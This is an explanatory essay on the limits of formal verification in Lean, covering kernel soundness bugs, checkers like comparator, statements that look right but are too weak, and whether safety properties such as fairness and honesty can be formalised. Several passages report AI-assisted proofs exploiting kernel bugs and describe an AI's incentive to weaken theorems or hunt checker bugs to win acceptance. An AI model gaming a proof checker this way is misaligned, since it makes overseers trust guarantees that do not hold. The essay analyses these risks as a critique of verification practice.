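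James Fetzer drew a stronger conclusion in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as a mathematical object, which runs on an abstract machine, from the physical process of a computer executing it. Proofs can settle questions about the mathematical object. What a physical machine will do depends on causes such as heat, wear and faulty parts, which people can learn about only by observation and experiment. Fetzer therefore held that no proof could, even in principle, guarantee how a computer will behave.

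The article caused an angry exchange in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that published it. Ten computer scientists wrote in a joint letter that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, because people who verify programs know they are reasoning about models and do not promise perfect machines. Another objection was that his argument would apply equally to other kinds of engineering. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about idealised steel, and nobody concludes that the calculation is pointless. The logician Jon Barwise took a similar view in 1989 and treated the dispute as a case of the old question of how mathematics applies to the world.

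Fetzer's logical point is correct, and his critics mostly did not deny it. But it applies equally to every proof, so it doesn't help anyone decide how much to rely on a particular one. That depends on how well its model fits the real system, and a proof makes the fit easier to check by stating the assumptions that someone has to test. For the crosswind car, one can measure how quickly the wind changes and how far off the sensor is, which takes much less effort than testing every sequence of gusts. If the wind can shift by 1.5 in a step, the argument no longer shows that the car stays within 3 units of the centre.

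Other assumptions are in the equations, where they are easier to overlook. The model puts no limit on wind speed, so after 100 steps the wind can be blowing at 100 units per step. The invariant then requires the car to steer against the wind with a sideways velocity of about 100, which the model allows because it doesn't limit the car's velocity either.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved which actions keep a car from hitting another in the same lane. They worked from the written description of a public benchmark, in which the action "brake" always slows the car down unless it has already stopped. In the benchmark's simulator, however, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 got a new target of 15 and sped up. The proof was correct for the description but did not apply to the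 simulator.

KeYmaera X's tools can also generate a monitor, a program that checks while the system runs whether the system's surroundings behave as the model predicts. For the dosing device, a monitor could compare each measured concentration with the predicted one and raise an alarm if the drug is leaving the blood too slowly. By then, however, the patient has already had the dose. When Prebet and colleagues tried such a check, the simulator departed from the model so often that the check would have switched off their safety mechanism in most situations. They replaced it with a weaker check that tests only whether the car is currently in a state that the proof covers.

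## What can still be wrong once the proof has been checked?

A theorem about a dosing device may not protect patients if its model of the body is wrong. Other problems can affect a theorem on any subject: the program that checked the proof may have a bug, the proof may rest on a false assumption, or the theorem may not mean what readers think it means.

### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that a number will always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Extensive computer searches have never found an exception. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did nanoda, a checker that other people had written separately in Rust. The proof contained no `sorry`. As Brossard (2026) points out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*,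 Lean also reported that the proof used no axioms, so `#print axioms` would not have revealed a problem.

The proof worked only because of a bug in the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which anything follows, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report. De Moura (2026) explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean allows a type's definition to refer to the type itself inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition into a simpler one before checking it, and the rewriting sometimes dropped part of the original, which then went unchecked. Nanoda checked that part but had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have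 rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

This was one of several such bugs that summer. Three days before Kumar's proof appeared, Lean's developers had released a fix for another, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Daniel Selsam, who led the work on Certigrad and is now at OpenAI, then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs and a possible sixth, including the two from July. In early 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 had also found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

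People writing ordinary Lean proofs were unlikely to trigger any of the Lean bugs by accident. All the bugs required metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean reads a file and can pass definitions directly to the kernel. In the Collatz case, Lean's normal front end would have rejected the faulty definition. De Moura still opposes restricting metaprogramming, because an attacker has other ways around the front end and the kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself.

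Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean and Rocq put too much in their kernels. Both kernels have built-in rules for self-referring types, and in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson attributes a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to its rules for recursive functions. Isabelle/HOL, which is not dependently typed, constructs such types and functions outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. A mistake in the construction then makes a definition fail, but cannot make a false theorem provable. Building everything this way takes a lot of work, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

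### Checking the proof again

Lean's developers recommend a tool, comparator, for checking proofs from people or programs that might cheat. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The untrusted proof is in a second file. Comparator runs that file in a sandbox, exports the resulting definitions and proof terms as plain data, confirms that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file, and passes the data to the kernel. This stops a proof author from, for example, redefining Lean's notation so that a theorem doesn't mean what it appears to mean. But two of the bugs listed for Lean 4.33.0, including the Collatz one, survive the export, so comparator needs a second checker to catch them.

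Paulson doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. On July 30 he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had just missed this one. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes from Selsam's search. This suggests that getting a false proof past two separately written kernels is much harder than getting it past one, although Selsam's AI was looking for bugs, so there is still no case here of a second checker catching a false proof that someone was relying on. The benefit also depends on how separate the kernels are. Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug because its treatment of these types was copied from the official kernel.

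A developer can also prove a checker correct, but every such proof has to assume something from outside the checker's logic. This is because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's or Rocq's can't prove its own consistency.

| Checker | What its developers have proved | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | nothing about the program | that it doesn't share the kernel's weakness or add a matching one |
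| Lean4Lean | part of a proof that it follows a formal account of Lean's type theory | the unfinished parts; in August 2026 the consistency proof left out inductive types, such as lists and trees |
| con-leche | everything it accepts has a model in set theory | set theory, Lean's compiler and runtime, and the official kernel, which checked the proof |
| con-ron | it follows con-leche's checking algorithm | set theory, the Rust compiler, and the tool that connects Rust programs to Lean |
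| MetaRocq | its checker accepts exactly the well-typed terms of a large part of Rocq's type theory | that computation in this theory always ends, and the features it leaves out, such as modules |

In con-leche's model, every type stands for a set, and a proof of a proposition stands for an element of the proposition's set. `False` stands for the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. Claude wrote the program and its correctness proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

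Con-ron protects against a fault in Lean's compiler. Such a fault could make the compiled con-leche program wrong despite its correctness proof, but the Rust compiler, which compiles con-ron, is unlikely to contain the same fault. Since October 2026, a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, has checked a project with the official kernel and all four alternatives. De Moura expects the proof of Lean4Lean to be complete within months.

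### Assumptions behind the proof

A proof can pass every kernel and still depend on something false. Suppose Marabou reports that the digit classifier `net` assigns every image within 0.1 of `x₀` to class 3. There are two ways to use this answer in Lean:

```lean
axiom solver_answer : Robust net x₀ (1/10) 3

theorem robust_by_axiom : Robust net x₀ (1/10) 3 := solver_answer

theorem robust_if (h : Robust net x₀ (1/10) 3) :
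    Robust net x₀ (1/10) 3 := h
```

Both theorems rely entirely on Marabou. `#print axioms` lists `solver_answer` for `robust_by_axiom` but only Lean's standard axioms for `robust_if`, because a condition written into a theorem is not an axiom. A reader has to look for that condition in the theorem's statement, and in a long development it can be one of dozens.

Using compiled code in a proof also widens the trusted base. To prove that 123,456 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, one can have the kernel do the calculation (the tactic `decide`) or have Lean compile the calculation, run it on the processor and accept the answer (`native_decide`). The second way is much faster for large calculations, such as bounding a network with thousands of weights, but it requires trusting the compiler and any hand-written machine code that the calculation uses.

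While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company Trail of Bits found a Lean function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. The function cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece starting at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. The kernel could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` "proved" that it wasn't. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had no bug here, and `#print axioms` lists an additional axiom with `native_decide` in its name, which shows that the proof depends on the compiler.

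Neural networks usually calculate in floating point. When George and colleagues built TorchLean, Lean's kernel had no definition of the language's built-in floating-point numbers. Lean 4.33.0, released in August 2026, added one, so the kernel can now prove by calculation that 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.3 in 64-bit arithmetic. Compiled programs still use the processor for floating-point arithmetic. Lean's developers compared the processor's results with the new definition on a standard collection of test cases, so the evidence that they agree comes from testing rather than proof.

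### Four questions about a Lean file

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to bring Lean into mathematics, listed four questions to ask about such code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
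4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Comparator helps with the third question, and additional kernels help with the fourth. Even the second can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

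The first question needs a reader who knows Lean. One of Buzzard's examples amounts to this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ k x y z : ℕ, 2 < k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

A statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem can compile in Lean and still be false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In this case, people would soon notice the mistake because they couldn't prove the statement.

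A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof then gets easier. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a statement deliberately. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. A simplified version of his trick is

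```lean
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (even : Even n) (h : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

In ordinary arithmetic, p + q − n = 0 means that p and q add up to n, but in Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so the equation means only that they add up to at most n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every n from 6 upwards. Karazoupis's version passed all six kernel checks, as it should have, because the formal statement is true. When he tested 999,998 even numbers, the pair had the right sum only for 6. In the simplified version, one hint of the problem is that the proof never uses the assumption that n is even.

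Similar mistakes can occur with the definition of robustness. If the radius ε is negative, no input is within that distance, so `Robust` holds for every network and every class. Image experiments often use a radius of 8/255. If a file first computes this as a natural number, Lean rounds it down to 0, and the theorem covers only the original image. Short extra theorems can catch such mistakes, for instance by proving that ε is positive or that a network known to be fragile fails the definition.

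A statement can also depend on more definitions than anyone wants to read. The company Axiom Math has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He regards the proof itself as by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for a complete list, because leaving out or misdescribing a group would probably make the theorem false. But a robustness theorem whose radius is accidentally zero can still be proved, so its proof is not evidence that the radius is right.

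Buzzard found that for around 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI published the code as accompanying the papers and never claimed that it proved their main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that some of it was unfinished. But a reader who sees a paper linked to checked Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

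A much smaller audit found the same weak spot. Artificial Wasteland, a website whose pages and proofs are written by an AI model, applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release, and eight theorems listed an axiom that the site had said they didn't use, because an update had changed which library proof Lean picked. Thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, which the kernels could not have caught because the mistakes were in the English.

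### The Lean theorem and the written proof

OpenAI announced a proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. It published a long paper with Lean code that it described as formalizing the paper's results. The proof caused a dispute about what the code had verified. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code and found that they differ.

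They first show how an AI can repair a proof while translating it. They gave ChatGPT this correct statement with an incorrect proof:

```text
claim:         x³ − x² − x + 1  ≥  0     for x ≥ −1
wrong proof:   it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative
correct:       it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

The written argument uses a wrong factorisation, which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the check did not cover the written argument, which is still wrong.

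In the Navier–Stokes case, one lemma in the paper bounds a certain function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result because it assumes control over one more derivative. The Lean version also differs from the paper in an estimate for the pressure and in how that estimate is proved. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's written proof is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

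Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can do it in every case. This worst-case result about all possible texts doesn't rule out checking a particular translation, as they did themselves.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a post on Buzzard's blog, Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean users (2026) see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, although they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also agree that many of OpenAI's informal and formal versions diverge. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean code can establish a theorem. The two views are compatible because they concern different statements. The Lean proof supports the final theorem and the lemmas as they appear in the code, but a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives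 has to check the paper's own proof.

For the safety of a network, the final theorem usually matters more than how it was proved. Once Lean has accepted a theorem that the network is robust, a mistake in how the accompanying report explains the proof does no harm. But most users will read the report and not the code, so a mistake in the radius, the set of inputs or the conditions is harmful.

### When an AI writes the proof

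Verifying software used to take so much work that hardly anyone did it. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic did this work with a partner, Theorem.

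A user of one of these libraries needs to read the theorem, but not the proof. One such theorem, about a library for RISC-V chips, establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not establish that the library computes the right results, or that programs are safe when they take larger inputs or use several threads. An AI can draft and explain such a statement, but users still have to decide whether it covers how they use the library. Programmers know how to define memory safety, but not everything that people want from an AI system.

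An AI that has to deliver an accepted proof has an incentive to weaken the statement, since that can make it easier to prove. Researchers' instructions to their systems show that they expect this. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describes semantically wrong or trivially true statements as the most common failure. It forbids the AI to drop or reinterpret conditions, and adds that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." Google DeepMind similarly warns that although the kernel has checked the proofs in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-formalised papers, humans must still verify that the formal statements match the informal ones.

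An AI could also look for another kernel bug, particularly if its training rewards every proof that Lean accepts. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator and fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours within a year. The specialist who bet against this expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but thinks Lean gives its users enough ways to inspect a suspicious proof.

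Size makes that inspection harder. Avigad and colleagues describe how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise sphere-packing results that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The mathematicians found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than starting again, so they threw it away. One Lean project now has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers cannot handle projects of this size.

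AI agents translated zlib into Lean and proved the translation correct. Gopinathan then used Claude to hunt for bugs in it, and jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results. In 105 million runs, the proved code had no memory errors, but Claude found two bugs outside the proofs. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The other let an attacker make the program stop working, which no theorem ruled out because the specification didn't cover it.

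## Which safety properties cannot be stated formally, and why?

A Lean user can state that a network is robust or that a program never crashes with a memory error. Nobody has yet stated, in a form Lean could check, that an AI system is honest or that it never helps a criminal. Undecidability is a common explanation, but it does not account for why honesty is hard to state. A property is undecidable if no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system has it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, derive the undecidability of such properties from Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs. The theorem is correct, but it does not apply to a fixed neural network.

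### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting the letter X. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program will output an X. To find out whether a program p stops, one could write a new program that runs p without showing its output and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when p stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

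This argument needs programs that may run forever. A feed-forward network always stops after a fixed number of operations. Its input also has a fixed number of bits, L, so there are only 2ᴸ possible inputs, and Melo and colleagues themselves point out that one could check them all. In Lean, using Mathlib:

```lean
def checkAll {n m : ℕ} (net : (Fin n → Bool) → (Fin m → Bool))
    (good : (Fin n → Bool) → (Fin m → Bool) → Bool) :
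    Decidable (∀ x, good x (net x) = true) :=
  inferInstance
```

Here `net` is any function from n bits to m bits, and `good` is a test that accepts or rejects an output for a given input. `Decidable` is the type of procedures that return either a proof of a statement or a proof of its negation. Lean automatically finds a procedure that tries every input. This would take far too long in practice, since an MNIST image with 8-bit pixels has 6,272 bits and there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such images. The obstacle is computation time, which better bounds can reduce.

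The definition also requires someone to provide `good`, the test that outputs must pass. Melo and colleagues note that with a usable test, nobody would need to verify the network, because one could run the test on each output and replace every rejected output with a harmless one. The combined system would then pass by construction. They consider defining the test the main practical difficulty.

Language models are a slightly more complicated case because their inputs vary in length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether some input makes a transformer encoder, a transformer that classifies a text, give a certain answer. With exact numbers and texts of any length, this question is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the texts have a maximum length, or if the transformer calculates with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. With a fixed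 number of bits, the information about a word's position must eventually repeat, so texts beyond a certain length need not be checked. Even so, every algorithm for the fixed-bit problem needs exponential time in the worst case.

### When undecidability returns

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop, with tools and memory outside the model. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. They also prove that an agent built from such transformers, with simple tools and unlimited memory, can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem therefore applies to such agents as it does to programs.

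Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use a very simple agent to show this:

```text
step 1:   run program p on the user's input, and wait for it to finish
step 2:   run the dangerous program q
```

The agent is safe exactly when p never stops. Suppose p searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes and stops if it finds one. Then the agent is safe only if the conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been trying to prove that since 1742. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes a Python interpreter, because the agent can pass q to the interpreter as data.

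Real agents have time limits and finite memory, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend building in a limit on the number of steps. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable if the agent's context, the stored values and the running time of each tool are all limited, and if a program can test whether a request is dangerous. A deterministic agent of this kind must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so one can simulate it until it does, though this may take exponentially many steps. Franco and Gershenson also show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe rules out a fast method. Limiting the total number of steps helps more, because randomised algorithms can check an agent's safety efficiently over a fixed number of steps, according to *Core Safety Values for Provably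 Corrigible Agents* (2025).

Even where undecidability applies, it only rules out a method that works for every agent. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular agent safe, just as it didn't prevent the proofs about zlib or a C compiler. The exceptions are contrived. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that keeps checking whether a given certification method has approved it, and misbehaves only once it has. A method that never makes mistakes can't approve this agent, so the agent never misbehaves. If Lean is sound, certifying agents by Lean proof is such a method, so there is a safe agent that nobody can prove safe in Lean.

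Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a fixed finite system is decidable in principle. But he argues that a truly general AI would modify itself, and that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. This argument, too, concerns only algorithms that must work in every case. One could still install only modifications that come with a checked proof, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones.

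All these results assume that someone has already said what counts as unsafe. Franco and Gershenson start from a known dangerous program and leave open what makes it dangerous, because they consider that partly subjective.

### Four kinds of obstacle

| What stands in the way | Examples | Current situation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental | An output stays within a given range. A small classifier keeps its answer within a small radius. | People have proved such properties, though often with assumptions about solvers or hardware. |
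| Cost | A language model never prints a certain password, whatever the prompt of up to 1,000 tokens. | The statement is exact, but there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts and no useful bounds. |
| The property is about the physical world | A car stays on the road. A drug's concentration stays below a limit. | The proofs cover a mathematical car or patient. |
| No agreed statement | A network recognises pedestrians. A lender is fair. A chatbot never helps an attacker. A model is honest. | There is nothing to prove yet, or there are several rival statements. |

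A property can move up the table when faster solvers or networks designed for verification reduce the computation a proof needs, or when better measurements justify a physical model. These advances don't help if nobody can specify the theorem to prove.

Brucker and Stell point out that the European standard for railway software and the Common Criteria for security both require a formal specification at their highest level of assurance, so a network without one cannot reach that level, however well it does in tests.

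### A demanding property that people could state

Differential privacy shows that a property can be subtle and important and still have an exact definition. If a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain mutation, someone who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the last patient's status. Removing names from the records does not guarantee privacy either. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that birth date, gender and postal code together identify 87% of the US population.

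Differential privacy therefore requires the program to add random noise. For any two databases d and d′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs:

```text
probability that the output for d is in S
    ≤   exp(ε) × probability that the output for d′ is in S
```

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the output about whether a given person's record was in the database. For the hospital's count, there is a simple way to satisfy this. If the true count is c, the program publishes the number z with probability

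```text
K · exp(−ε · |z − c|)
```

where K is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding or removing one patient changes c by at most 1. This changes |z − c| by at most 1 and the probability by at most a factor of exp(ε). With ε = 0.1, no published number becomes more than about 10.5% more likely because of one patient.

Producing exactly this noise on a computer is difficult. Attackers have exploited rounding errors in noise generated with floating-point numbers to recover private data. De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert, a Lean library that uses exact arithmetic to generate both this noise and a bell-shaped alternative, and proved that each has the right distribution. They also proved that the bell-shaped noise satisfies a variant of differential privacy, using results from Fourier analysis already in Mathlib. The proofs are more than 12,000 lines long. Amazon Web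 Services uses the verified algorithms in its privacy products, but users still have to trust the source of random bits and the tool that translates the Lean code for deployment.

The definition refers only to the probabilities of a program's outputs, so a proof does not have to model what the records mean, who is attacking or what the attacker already knows.

People still have to choose which version of the definition to use. A popular weaker version allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ, and a program that publishes the entire database with probability δ can satisfy it. De Medeiros and colleagues prove results from a few properties that several definitions share, so one proof can serve more than one definition. People also have to choose ε and decide what counts as one person's record. If a patient appears in ten rows and the definition protects single rows, the guarantee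 for that patient is only exp(10ε).

### Perception: which images show a pedestrian?

Engineers wrote nine formal properties for a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. One example, given by Cordeiro and colleagues, is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property is easy to state because the network's five inputs are already distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead" is a range of angles.

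If the input were a camera image, someone would have to define which combinations of pixel values show an aircraft directly ahead. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked how to specify the software a car uses to distinguish humans from other objects, which raises the same problem. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) judged it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a task that imitates human perception.

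Engineers don't know how to write a formula that determines whether an image contains a pedestrian, who may be close or far away, in a raincoat or a wheelchair, or half hidden behind a van. If they did, the formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, and they wouldn't need to train a network. Even an ideal formula could not always be right, because a photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels as a person standing there.

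Robustness properties do not require a formal definition of what an image shows, because they start from an image that a human has already labelled, such as a photograph of a street. But they cover only images with nearly the same pixel values, and a new photograph of the same street differs too much to be included.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole car instead. For an automatic braking system, they require

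```text
at all times:   if the car is moving, its distance from every object is more than Δ
```

This specification doesn't mention images, but proving it requires a model of how streets produce images, because the car brakes only if the network reacts to what the camera records. The difficulty is therefore in modeling the world rather than in writing the specification. Simulators and other partial substitutes can supply such a model, but only for the scenes they can generate.

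### Meaning: rewordings don't form a ball

Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to admit it is not human when a user asks. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tried to verify a network that recognises this question, which users can phrase in endless ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?"

Another program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, which the network takes as input. One can then prove robustness in a ball around the embedding, as for images, but almost no points in the ball correspond to a sentence. Casadio and colleagues found that small balls are easy to verify but contain hardly any rewordings of the sentence, and that enlarging the balls to include more rewordings makes verification harder.

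A region can also include sentences it should not. When a language model was asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not a question about the chatbot's identity. If the embedding of that answer lies in the verified region, the theorem guarantees that the network misclassifies it.

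Casadio and colleagues generated rewordings of each sentence and enclosed their embeddings in a box, rotated to fit closely. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and captured more unseen rewordings. But the theorem is still about a box of numbers, and people have to test with examples whether the box matches the meaning of the question.

The distance between two texts is generally a poor guide to how much their meanings differ. Changing "wine" to "water" in "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" makes it a different medical question. "Can I drink while I'm on these tablets?" shares few words with the original but asks almost the same thing.

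### Fairness: several exact definitions that conflict

Seshia and colleagues list several definitions of fairness, including that similar people get similar decisions, that every group has the same acceptance rate, and that a decision would be the same if the person belonged to another group. Lean can express the first given a definition of similarity, the second given probabilities for the applicants, and the third given a model of cause and effect.

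The trouble is that reasonable definitions can contradict each other. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this for yes-or-no predictions in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had published a similar result for risk scores in 2016. Suppose a bank gets 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group A but only 20 in group B would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
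|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would default | 10 | 4 |
| Share of good borrowers who get a loan | 80% | 80% |
| Share of loans that borrowers repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of bad borrowers who get a loan | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants who get a loan | 50% | 20% |

The bank treats the groups equally by the first two percentages and unequally by the last two. A cleverer algorithm cannot fix this. If p is the share of a group that would repay, t the share of good borrowers who get a loan, and v the share of loans that borrowers repay, then

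```text
share of bad borrowers who get a loan   =   t · p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v
```

If both groups have the same t and v but different p, the result must differ between them, unless the bank never lends to a bad borrower or never lends to a good one.

A definition can also be too easy to satisfy. Here is a lender that approves everyone:

```lean
def approve (_income : ℕ) (_group : Bool) : Bool := true

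theorem ignores_group (income : ℕ) (g h : Bool) :
    approve income g = approve income h := rfl
```

A lender that approves every applicant gives the same answer whatever the applicant's group, and its acceptance rates are equal across groups. It also lends to people who cannot repay, which may ruin them. Lean can verify that a model meets whichever definition of fairness the bank chooses, and can prove that two definitions conflict, but it cannot determine which kind of unequal treatment is worse.

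### Harm: the same answer for two people

An explanation of a security flaw helps both a programmer trying to fix it and an attacker trying to exploit it. Both may send the chatbot the same question and get the same answer. A test like `good`, which takes only the question and the answer as input, must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them if only the attacker's case is unacceptable.

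Agents have the same problem with actions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in language model agents, gives the example of an agent that has permission to read a user's email. The agent could use this permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links, and both uses are within its permissions.

Adding the attacker to the specification makes it much more complicated. An answer helps attackers only if they didn't already know it and couldn't easily find it elsewhere, so the theorem would need a model of their knowledge, skills and other sources. They might also split a plan into harmless-looking questions and ask a different chatbot each one. Franco and Gershenson prove a general version of this problem, showing that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

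People also disagree about what harm is. In one of Franco and Gershenson's examples, Alice and Bob both consider a program safe because neither notices any effect, but it harms Eve. Refusing every request would prevent the chatbot's answers from doing harm, but it would also leave a programmer without help fixing a security flaw.

### An attempt to state honesty in Lean

Take the sentence "the model never asserts what it believes to be false." Its logical form is simple:

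```lean
def Honest {Text Claim : Type} (neg : Claim → Claim) (reply : Text → Text)
    (Asserts Believes : Text → Claim → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ prompt claim, Asserts (reply prompt) claim → ¬ Believes prompt (neg claim)
```

`reply` is the model, `neg` turns a claim into its denial, `Asserts` relates a text to the claims it makes, and `Believes` relates a prompt to what the model believes when it answers. Lean accepts this definition because `Asserts` and `Believes` are inputs that somebody else has to provide. Without further conditions, it is easy to provide useless ones:

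```lean
theorem no_beliefs {Text Claim : Type} (neg : Claim → Claim)
    (reply : Text → Text) (Asserts : Text → Claim → Prop) :
    Honest neg reply Asserts (fun _ _ => False) :=
  fun _ _ _ h => h
```

Suppose a theorem states that a model never contradicts its beliefs. If the formal definition of belief assigns no beliefs to any model, the theorem holds for every model, including one that outputs "bleach is a medicine" to users. A meaningful theorem needs acceptable definitions of assertion, truth and belief.

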